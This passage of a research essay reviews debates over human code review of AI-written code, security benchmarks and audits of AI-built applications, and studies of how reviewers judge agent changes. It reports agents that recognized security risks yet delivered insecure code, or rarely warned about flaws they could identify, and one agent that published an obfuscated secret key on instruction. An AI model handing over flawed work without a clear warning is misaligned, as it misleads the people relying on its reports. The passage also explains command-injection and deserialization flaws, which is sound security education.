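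Dudycz (2026), in *Make the change easy, then make the easy change*, defends reviewing pull requests, though he admits he has never been a fan of them. He cites G. K. Chesterton's rule that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to end review.

### Human attention where the risk is

Osmani's view changed during 2026. In January he wanted teams to require human sign-off, and a person to think through possible attacks on any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input. By June, in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), he thought it was no longer practical for a person to read every line, because agents produce too much code. He also rejects having one agent write the code, another review it and a third decide whether the work is done. Such models often miss the same errors, so they can confidently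 agree on a mistake with no person there to notice it.

He argues that how much review a change needs depends mainly on its "blast radius", meaning what happens if it is wrong. How long the code will stay in use and how many people must understand it also matter. A change to a settings file needs a linter and a glance. A change to payments needs tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who is responsible for that system. The same rule applies whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

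One of Osmani's examples is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, uses an automated gate to check the results and steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani finds this rational for someone without a large team or a ten-year-old system to maintain, but warns companies with many users against copying it.

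He leaves several jobs to people even when they don't read the diff. Somebody must decide whether a change is worth making and look out for behaviour that nobody specified. People should also check a sample of the changes that agents have approved. An AI review is "a sensor, not a verdict", because whoever merges a change is responsible for it.

In October, Wang (2026) took the idea further in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. At Anthropic, after a change to Claude Code has been through tests and AI review, a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one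 person involved, who can be the author. This goes beyond Anthropic's earlier position in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which described approval as "still a human call".

The Claude Code team also tries to make mistakes easy to undo. It puts new features behind switches so that it can turn them off quickly, tries them on Anthropic's staff first and releases them gradually. If the team has to reverse more changes or deal with more incidents, it takes this as a sign that it hasn't really saved any human time. But those figures include only the faults that somebody notices, and a leak of invoices might go unnoticed.

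In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026), the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wants most human judgement to come before the code is written. Colleagues would design and program together, then review "by exception". The exceptions include major changes to architecture, sensitive security boundaries, unfamiliar parts of critical systems and anything the team feels unsure about.

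Laycock responds to Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), which describes a system at Meta that automates the review of selected lower-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people. Houck approves of sorting changes by risk but fears that teams will lose the knowledge they gain from reading each other's code. Laycock shares this worry but doubts that mandatory review does much to prevent the loss, because engineers need to understand "systems, not diffs".

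Monperrus also keeps people for high-risk changes, but would let agents sign off most changes alone. Osmani argues in his June essay that a person should own every merge, even after only a light read. The Claude Code team falls somewhere between them, since Anthropic's classifier can require no approval at all.

Either way, a person or a program has to sort the changes correctly. Deleting the ownership condition looks like harmless tidying, and a classifier would send the change to a person only if it recognized that the line protects private data. Requiring a person to read every change to code that handles customer data would catch the deletion, but in a company whose whole product handles customer data, that means reading almost every change.

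### People check the specification, machines check the code

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review without a specification is circular. A reviewing model that sees only the code can check whether it is consistent and conventional, but not whether it does what the company wanted. If the writing and reviewing models were trained on similar data, they may also make the same mistakes. Using a reviewing model from a different developer makes shared mistakes less likely, but that model still has no statement of what the code is for.

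Zietsman's remedy is an executable specification, a set of examples that a program can run against the code. For the invoice feature, one example might read:

```
Given an invoice that belongs to customer A
When customer B requests it
Then the server refuses
```

Programmers or agents write a little code to connect these lines to the software. The check then passes or fails consistently, whoever wrote the feature. It would reject both the original faulty version and the later tidying that removed the ownership condition. Reviewers don't have to notice the problem, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

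An independent researcher, Zietsman would put specifications first, automatic pass-or-fail checks second and AI review last. The paper's three small experiments with planted bugs offer some support for this order. It also sorts faults by whether a specification could catch them, and assigns each kind a remedy:

| Kind of fault | Main remedy |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that somebody could have specified but didn't | Write the missing example |
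| Too many combinations of inputs to write out | Tests that generate inputs, and AI reviewers that differ from the writer |
| Faults that appear only in a running system, such as timing errors | Monitoring and load tests |
| Poor structure, such as a half-finished redesign | Automatic rules about structure, then AI review to advise a person |
| A specification that describes the wrong thing | Feedback from users |

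According to the last row, people still have to find errors in the specification, because code that correctly implements a wrong specification will pass the checks.

Markus Eisele's O'Reilly article *The right amount of spec for agentic development* bases its case on effort. A short prompt lets the agent start writing at once, but the user then has to review the output, explain what the prompt meant, ask for changes and start again. Somebody has to judge each result against the real goal, and that person "becomes the oracle", the testing term for whatever decides if an output is correct. A full formal specification also takes a lot of work, so Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, asks only for enough specification to make correctness checkable. Zietsman adds that models have made this easier, because they can draft the examples and leave people to check that each one matches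 what the company means.

Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* argues that people should review specifications, plans and acceptance criteria instead of 500-line diffs, and treat the code as a product of the specification. O'Reilly's *Beyond code review* draws a comparison with compilers, which turn a programmer's code into machine instructions that hardly anyone has read for decades.

The comparison with a compiler overstates how exact most specifications are. A compiler translates a language with precise rules, while an agent working from an English specification has to fill in whatever it leaves out. An invoice specification without the ownership example would be no safer than the plan that omitted the rule.

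Precision also gets harder to maintain as a system grows. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online-banking software, relied on a review of the specification, a mathematical proof that a central rule holds, and checks while the program ran, rather than line-by-line inspection of the code. But once the specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections. A separate test for each requirement would reveal such gaps, unless the AI had dropped the test too.

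### The factual questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities. As a way of catching faults, reading a change is worth the cost if

$$f \times m \times h \times L > c$$

Here *f* is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, *m* is the share of such faults that get past the tests and AI reviewers, and *h* is the share of those missed faults that a human reader would catch. *L* is the loss that one such fault causes, and *c* is the cost of reading the change.

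If one change in ten has a serious fault, automated checks miss a fifth of these faults, and a human reader catches a quarter of the missed ones, then one reading in 200 prevents a fault (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005). If each reading takes half an hour and costs $50, reading pays for itself when the average fault it prevents would cost more than $10,000. A fault that leaks invoices could easily cost more than that, though one that misaligns a button would cost far less.

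I invented these numbers to show where the positions differ. Monperrus expects *m* to keep shrinking and thinks *h* is low for agent-written code. Osmani looks first at *L*, which varies from one change to the next. Zietsman wants to reduce *m* by writing better specifications. Allspaw's reply is partly about *h*, because *h* counts only the faults that automated checks miss, and those may be the ones that depend on knowledge outside the repository.

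The formula also leaves out some of what Foster and Allspaw value. A company might find that reading code doesn't pay as a way of catching faults, and still want someone on staff who can explain the invoice system when it breaks at night. How much that is worth is partly a matter of judgement, but evidence can help with the other questions:

- How often does AI-written code contain serious faults, particularly ones that an attacker could use?
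- How many of those faults do people catch, given the amount of code that agents now send them? Glyph and Monperrus expect reviewers to miss a lot. Even Foster calls people mediocre readers of code.
- How many do AI reviewers catch, and do they miss the same ones as the model that wrote the code? If they do, adding another agent will help much less than Monperrus hopes.
- Can tests and specifications replace reading, or do they omit the same unwritten rules as the original request?
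- What does human review cost in time and delay, and how much of that cost comes back later as repairs and incidents when a company cuts it?

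## Security failures in AI-written code

The risk of leaving code unread depends partly on how often agents write exploitable flaws. Researchers have given agents tasks with known traps, attacked websites that agents built, and compared AI-written code with human-written code from the same projects. Their results range from alarming to fairly reassuring, largely because they studied very different code.

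### Why working code can be insecure

Functional tests usually supply input that an ordinary user would enter, so a program can pass them all and still execute an attacker's commands.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, give an example where one line makes the difference. A Java program has to attach storage to a server by running an operating-system command called `mount`, using paths that users have saved. In simplified form, a programmer can start the command in two ways:

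```java
// one string, which a shell interprets
new ProcessBuilder("sh", "-c", "mount " + source + " " + target).start();

// separate arguments, with no shell
new ProcessBuilder("mount", source, target).start();
```

Both versions attach the storage. But a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. If the saved path is `/data; echo hello`, the shell version also runs `echo`, and an attacker would use a more harmful command. Without a shell, the semicolon is just part of the file name. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers types of security flaws, lists this flaw as CWE-78, OS command injection.

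Six agents attempted this task. Four passed the arguments separately and two built a string for the shell, but the code from all six passed the same 12 functional tests. More tests with ordinary paths would not have revealed the difference, and neither would trying the feature by hand. Checking the code against the request wouldn't help either, because hardly anyone who asks for a storage feature specifies that it mustn't run commands hidden in a path.

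### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The benchmark contains 150 scenarios based on real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from CVE, a public register of known flaws. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. For each scenario, the researchers removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked an agent to write it again. They created three versions of each scenario, removing the affected functions (155 lines on average), the whole files (1,782 lines) or a larger part of the project (4,120 lines), for a total of 450 tasks.

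The agent gets the rest of the project and a specification that covers only what the code should do. For the storage task, the specification gives the `mount` command but leaves open how the program starts it. The experts checked that no clause revealed the fix or steered the agent towards the flawed design.

Hidden functional and security tests then grade the result. The security tests attack the running program to see whether the attack works. Before using a set of tests, the researchers ran it on the vulnerable code, where the attack had to succeed, and on the repaired code, where it had to fail. They also pasted the text of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when a program runs, and rejected any tests that the code then passed. This check catches tests that only search the code for certain words, as some of those inherited from an earlier project did.

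Each agent had one attempt per task, with no internet access and nobody to ask.

| Model | Code works | Code works and withstands the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% |

Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those programs (72%) contained a known type of security flaw. Someone who checked only that the code worked would have accepted all 297. Each of the 150 scenarios came in three sizes, and the model wrote secure code at all three in only 18 scenarios. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model produced a secure solution.

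Code written for larger tasks was no less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from 20.0% when it filled in functions to 30.7% when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to recreate the flawed design implied by the surrounding code, while an agent designing a whole module chooses its own checks. Taking more steps made little difference. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the best result, and for most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as vulnerable ones.

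### Which flaws agents avoid

The researchers sorted the flaws into eight families. The rates below are the share of code that both worked and withstood the attacks, combined across all six models and all three sizes.

| Family | What the flaw lets an attacker do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Make the program read or write memory it should not touch, or crash | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Reach files outside the intended folder, or upload a dangerous file | 24.3% |
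| Injection | Hide commands or scripts in input, so that they run | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Send data that creates harmful objects when the program loads it | 19.0% |
| Access control | See or change things that belong to somebody else | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Send values that the program should have refused | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch something the attacker cannot reach directly | 2.4% |
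| Information exposure | Read data that a response should have left out | 0.7% |

The faulty invoice download is an access control flaw, which the catalogue lists as CWE-639. The six models made 126 attempts at the benchmark's seven scenarios of this type. The code worked in 124 attempts, and in 25 of those it was also secure.

Wu and colleagues think agents secure code mainly as a side effect of writing it well. A memory-safety check usually sits right next to the operation it protects. In one task from libheif, a library that reads photo files, the code must follow an image's list of references to other images. This list can be empty in a malformed file. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list is empty, as a careful programmer would, and never discussed an attack in its transcript. Five of the six models included the check in some form. GPT-5.6-Sol took the first item without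 checking that there was one, and its program crashed.

The families at the bottom of the table depend on an unstated policy. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, has a function that fetches whatever an address points to. If a user supplies an address that begins with `file://`, the function reads a file from the server's disk, and the code does not specify who may read it. The official fix allows only files in the models folder. None of the six agents added this restriction, so an outsider could have read the server's list of user accounts.

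This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Code injection, where the program runs an attacker's code, can often be fixed with a fairly local change, yet agents avoided it in only 4.9% of attempts. The lowest rates also come from few cases, with 3 secure results in 126 attempts for request forgery and 1 in 144 for information exposure. Some of these policies may be impossible to guess from the materials, but a company's rules about its data apply even when nobody tells the agent about them.

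### A settings importer that passed its tests

Kimi-K3's attempt at one Java task shows how thorough testing can miss a security flaw. The agent had to rebuild a service that exports an application's settings as an archive of YAML files and imports such archives. YAML is a text format in which a line such as `timeout: 30` sets a value. The specification required the service to turn each file into a set of names and values but left the parsing method to the agent.

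Kimi-K3 used SnakeYAML, a common Java library, with its default settings:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

This reads ordinary settings correctly. But a YAML file can also contain a tag that names a type of Java object, and the default parser in this project creates whatever object the tag names. The hidden security tests uploaded files with such tags. Some created new files on the server, and one made the server contact an outside address. The secure version needs a stricter parser:

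```java
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

It rejects the dangerous tags and reads ordinary settings in the same way.

Kimi-K3 read eleven other files for context, compiled the project and wrote its own tests. While running them, it found and fixed a bug that would have made the importer report success on a corrupt archive after importing nothing. By the end, all 33 of its checks passed. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the agent had never tried a malicious archive, only valid ones and a damaged one.

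Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the stricter parser. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code also didn't compile. A scanner can check for this flaw because, unlike a missing ownership rule, it looks the same in every program that uses the library.

### How much the 25% figure covers

The finding that three-quarters of the code was insecure comes from hard cases and can't be generalised to all AI-written code. Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by how many files the repair touched, how many lines it changed and how large the project was, then took the hardest in each language. In the final selection, they favoured the most severe types of flaw. Many everyday changes, such as moving a button, carry no comparable security risk.

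Every scenario is also based on code that once had the flaw. The remaining code may lead an agent to reintroduce it, as may the model's memory of the original projects, many of which are public. When the team's experts examined 120 failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original vulnerable code from memory.

No people attempted the tasks, so there is no human score. It probably wouldn't be 100%, because the tasks only include scenarios that the original developers got wrong at least once. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the specifications and tests, but it came third, so there is little reason to suspect it had an advantage. Claude Fable 5 lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter blocked them. Newer models have since appeared and may do better. Code that passed the tests may still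 have other flaws.

Results are somewhat better on two other benchmarks. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch, and SusVibes has 186 in which an agent changes an existing Python project. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the correct BaxBench programs. In Kadam's own tests, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of SusVibes tasks, compared with 66% for Claude Fable 5 on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Kadam also found that, among 13 current models, the more capable ones generally wrote more secure code.

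Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) shows less progress, with an average pass rate of 56%, against 55% in its first report. Veracode gave 80 tasks to 11 new models, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. That is below the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored a year earlier, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025). Veracode sells code-security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code.

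Veracode's pass rates for particular flaws also differ sharply from the Last Secure Code Benchmark's. Models passed 83% of Veracode's tests for SQL injection, in which input alters a database command, but only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which input becomes a script in another visitor's browser. The order was reversed on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where the rates were 19.4% and 31.5%. These figures reflect the tasks as much as the models, so a company shouldn't use them to decide which types of flaw it can stop checking for.

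### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure as well as functional code. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3 from 21.3% to 38.2% and Qwen3.8-Max from 22.0% to 37.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, from 18.0% to 19.1%. The share of working programs changed by about three points at most. The gains for the other three models are large for one added sentence, which suggests that these models can write more secure code than they do by default.

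Even so, more than half of GPT-5.6-Sol's results failed. With the reminder, the three models that improved produced working, secure code about half the time on memory safety, file handling and deserialization. Success rates on request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. A general request for security does not specify which data an agent should withhold.

Older models gained less from such instructions. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found that a security prompt lowered the share of vulnerable answers only from 64.8% to 60.8%. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 50 prompts and judged the code with their own company's analysis tool.

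Training a coding agent on security tasks, with feedback from functional and security tests, can also help. In *SecureVibe* (2026), this raised results by up to 10.9 points on SusVibes and 4.8 on BaxBench.

### Copying flaws from nearby code

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether an agent picks up flaws from the existing code it reads before writing. They took 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a memory-safety vulnerability had once existed, removed the code and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary check.

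When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%, and the least affected model's fell by 25 points. The five models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than any in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

In another experiment, three of the models built 96 new web backends alongside finished applications that the new one didn't need. Insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 points compared with no neighbours, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8 points between the two. The 3.4-point drop isn't directly comparable with the 35.4-point figure, which has a different baseline. The effect was probably larger in the C and C++ projects because the agents had to rely on the surrounding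 code to do the task.

Many teams reasonably tell agents to follow the style of the existing code, but this makes the problem worse. The instruction widened GPT-5.6 Sol's gap in the C and C++ tasks from 49 to 55 points. Warning agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed the gaps to between 11 and 32 points. In the backend tasks, such prompts also made agents copy less from secure examples, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of picking out the insecure parts.

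The agents could often identify flaws in their own code when asked, but they rarely warned about them when they finished. Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether their own vulnerable C and C++ solutions contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 included a warning with 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra with none.

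Blain and Noiseux found much the same with older models, which recognized 70 of the 89 flaws in their own code on review. This is encouraging for AI review, but both teams asked only about code they knew was vulnerable, so the results don't measure how many false alarms the same question would raise on sound code.

In a company's old codebase, an agent can copy an existing flaw into new code. If the receipts page doesn't check who owns a receipt, for example, an agent may well base the invoice page on it.

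### Flaws in software that people use

Benchmark programs never hold real customer data, so Deng, Fan and Meng examined live websites in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). They collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds websites from a description. AI had written at least 90% of the code in each application. They then audited a random sample of 200 web applications from the 984 that the public could visit.

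AI agents first searched the 200 applications and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After the duplicates were merged, another agent discarded reports with no workable attack and sent harmless probes to the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed each remaining case and counted it only if both considered it exploitable, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. At least one was found in 182 of the applications (91%), and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity. The largest category was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications.

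More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. This supports the pattern in the Last Secure Code Benchmark with evidence from real sites. Other flaws had more unusual histories:

- One login page contained a note to add the password check later. Nobody did, so the site never checked passwords at all.
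- One project's instructions told the agent to disguise a secret OpenAI key by shifting its characters and then publish it with the code. The agent obeyed.
- One agent wrote backups containing email addresses and scrambled passwords, apparently expecting the user to keep them private. The user uploaded them to a public repository.
- One program called an encryption function that does not exist. The call failed, and the program carried on without effective encryption.

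Invented functions caused only 13 of the flaws, probably because most such mistakes break the program and somebody notices. Models can also invent the names of outside libraries. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) say in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that reviewers have not learned to expect this error. An attacker could publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next project to install it would run that code.

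Deng and colleagues also cite CVE-2025-48757, a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The databases behind sites made with Lovable had missing or weak row-level security, the database rules that set which records each visitor may read or change. Without adequate rules, people who had not logged in could access other users' data, a failure similar to the invoice problem.

The audit has no comparison group of human-built sites. It also covers applications built with very little human input, typically with about eight days between first and last commit, so it provides little evidence about companies that review their changes. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites an earlier study of 7,703 public files attributed to AI, in which a scan found at least one weakness in 12.1%. The audit's rate for whole applications is much higher, at least partly because the median application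 in Deng's collection has 100 files and an attack on a live site finds more kinds of flaw than a scan does.

Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws to see whether an agent would repeat them. With a short request and a mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production cut the rate to 11.0%, and giving it a set of security instructions cut the rate to 11.9%. Asking it to review its own changes (23.8%) or switching to the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol (26.2%) had little effect.

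Unexpectedly, a detailed prompt with technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%. From the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the agent followed the details literally and used less of its own judgement about security. This may matter when one model plans and another implements, since a planner's instructions are also detailed and technical. If the plan omits a security rule, the implementer might be less likely to add it. The researchers did not test this arrangement.

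In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A person who reads neither the code nor the agent's messages would miss these warnings and comments.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces publicly recorded vulnerabilities (CVEs) to AI-written code through signs that coding tools leave in a project's history. By 24 March 2026 it had found 78 confirmed cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

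These numbers don't measure what share of vulnerabilities AI causes. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the count a lower bound because many projects remove the traces of AI tools. Zhao estimates that the true number is perhaps five to ten times higher. Some of the increase must come from the growing amount of AI-written code.

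### Comparisons with human-written code

People write insecure code too, so a high rate of flaws in AI-written code doesn't prove that agents are worse. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. The team searched public projects up to the end of 2025 for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They then matched each piece of AI-written code with human-written code of similar length, in the same language and project, that was written before AI code first appeared there.

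The scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. The AI-written code also contained fewer passwords and keys.

About half of all the alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which is seldom dangerous, so the similar rate of high-risk alerts is more informative than the overall difference. The AI-written code in the comparison was code that developers had chosen to keep, probably after some editing, and were willing to label as AI-written. A scanner also can't detect most missing ownership rules, so the comparison leaves out much of what went wrong on the sites that Deng and colleagues audited.

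Improta and colleagues instead compared raw model output with 787,562 human-written functions, having models write a new version of each function from its short description. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security findings than the human ones, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity memory flaws. Mao and colleagues found the reverse, with fewer high-risk alerts for AI-written code in Python and Java and more in C. Developers' choices and edits may explain some of this difference, as may differences in the models used. Improta and colleagues mainly used older models, but on 600 especially difficult tasks, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still wrote code with security findings about a third of the time.

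Records of later repairs are also fairly favourable to AI. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reversed Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human changes in the same projects, but reversed those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. For all three agents compared, AI-written changes came just before a bug fix less often than chance would predict. But these records cover defects of every kind, not just security flaws, and include only those that somebody noticed.

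On this evidence, AI-written code that developers select and keep may be about as risky per line as human-written code, at least for flaws that scanners can detect. But agents also change how much code a team merges. At about half a high-risk alert per 1,000 lines, a team that merges 10,000 lines a month adds about 5 such alerts. If agents raise its output to 30,000 lines, it adds about 15.

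## How well people find faults in AI-written code

Suppose a team used to introduce five risky flaws a month, and its reviewers caught three. If agents raise the number to 15, the reviewers must catch 13 to still let no more than two through. Monperrus expects them to do worse, in which case an approval would be very weak evidence that the code is safe.

Researchers have counted how often people review agents' code changes and asked reviewers how they judge those changes. They know less about how many faults reviewers find, and most of the evidence on this comes from flaws planted in code that agents didn't write.

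### How often people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the other 12,975, agents alone reviewed 58.8%, people alone reviewed 10.1%, and both reviewed 31.1%. (The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but its counts, 4,034 out of 12,975, give 31.1%.) So only about one in six of all the pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

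The real review rate is probably higher, since Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody left a comment, even if a maintainer had read every line before approving it. The rate was also low for code written by humans. In projects with pull requests of both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from humans. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, but it suggests that the low rate has more to do with how these projects work than with who wrote the code.

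In the same projects, people were the only reviewers for 25.2% of reviewed human pull requests, but for only 8.1% of reviewed agent pull requests. About 26% of people's comments on agand pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human ones. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), so these comments don't prove that anybody examined the code.

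*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports much higher rates of human review for open-source AI research projects. It counts any formal review by a person other than the author, which would include an approval without comments. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. It fell below 30% for "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, but people had reviewed only about half of that group's pull requests in early 2024.

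Human reviewers in these projects also comment less than they used to. By June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others. Hurried reading could explain the drop, but so could longer changes or AI reviewers making the small comments that people used to make.

When people discuss AI-written code in review, they go through slightly more rounds than they do for human-written code. Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers may have taken more care, the code may have needed more repairs, or agents may have misunderstood comments and needed telling twice.

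### How reviewers say they judge AI-written code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports how reviewers decide whether to approve a change. It surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, nearly four in five of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

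| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| I start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| I have checked enough when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I have checked enough when I can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains, I approve and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If a doubt remains, I block the change until somebody resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
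| I stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The two rows about doubt describe a common situation where part of a change is probably fine but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available. Respondents would most often ask for specific evidence if a colleague wrote the code, but block the change if an agent did.

Respondents said they would use about three kinds of check on average, whether the code was written by AI or by a person, but the mix differed. For AI-written code, more would run or inspect the tests (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-written code), fewer would ask for clarification, and about a fifth would rewrite part of the difficult logic themselves to see whether they got the same result. An agent's own tests can have the same gaps as its code, which may explain why reviewers use tests more but accept them less often as sufficient.

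These answers show what people believe they do. The question about human-written code always came first, on the same page, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. The GitHub data doesn't show the same strictness, since people took part in reviews of agents' and humans' changes about equally often. A reviewer can sincerely hold AI-written code to a higher standard but lack the time to apply it.

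### Why plausible code is hard to judge

Rahman and colleagues also asked what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. The most common reason, given by 40.5% of the 158 people who described them as harder, was that the code missed something about the project, such as an undocumented rule or an earlier design decision. About 30% said they couldn't tell what the code was meant to do or whether the person submitting it understood it. Similar shares complained that nobody could answer for the change, and that code that looked right turned out to be wrong.

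Reviewers rarely work out every line from scratch, so they look for signs of where to slow down. One sign is the author's record, because someone who has maintained the billing system for five years probably knows who may see an invoice. Another is unclear names and disorganized structure, which suggest that the author was confused. A language model writes tidy code with sensible names whether or not it has understood the task, so reviewers lose that second sign.

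A reviewer who is suspicious of a colleague's code can ask, for example, why it looks up the invoice by its number alone. The colleague will either give a reason or notice the mistake. The person who prompted an agent may never have looked at that line. They can pass the question on to the agent, but its answer will sound plausible and also need checking. In the survey, 70.9% would ask a human author for clarification, compared with 50.0% who would ask the person behind an AI-written change.

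The reviewer then has to reconstruct the reasoning alone. Respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on each. For AI-written changes, running the code and checking the surrounding code ranked higher, while reading the description of the change and writing feedback ranked lower. If the rankings reflect how they work, the author and the reviewer learn less from each other, and that learning was one of the older reasons for reviewing code.

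### Labels, complexity and long changes

If the difficulty lies in the code and the missing author, the label "written by AI" alone should make little difference. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 participants. Each reviewed a change that included a proposed revision and decided whether to accept the revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label named a human or an AI as the source, and whether the revision was correct.

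The labels had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The survey respondents may therefore overestimate how much stricter they are with AI, or they may be reacting to features of real agent-written changes that a label can't reproduce. Smaller experiments have found that knowing the source has some effect. In one by Tang and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and performed better, when they knew that a language model had written the code.

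The result on complexity matters more for agents, which can produce a large, tangled change as easily as a small one. About a quarter of the people who found AI-written changes harder to approve complained about their scope or volume. Reviewers are more effective on smaller changes, which supports Foster's advice to keep changes to a few hundred lines.

The order of the files in a long change affects what reviewers notice. Slides published by It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site about software research, describe an experiment in which rearranging the files made participants 175% more likely to find a bug. The slides recommend that reviewers choose deliberately where to start. Review tools often list files alphabetically, regardless of risk. Someone reviewing a 30-file change from an agent would do better to read the database queries before the button styles.

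### How many planted flaws reviewers find

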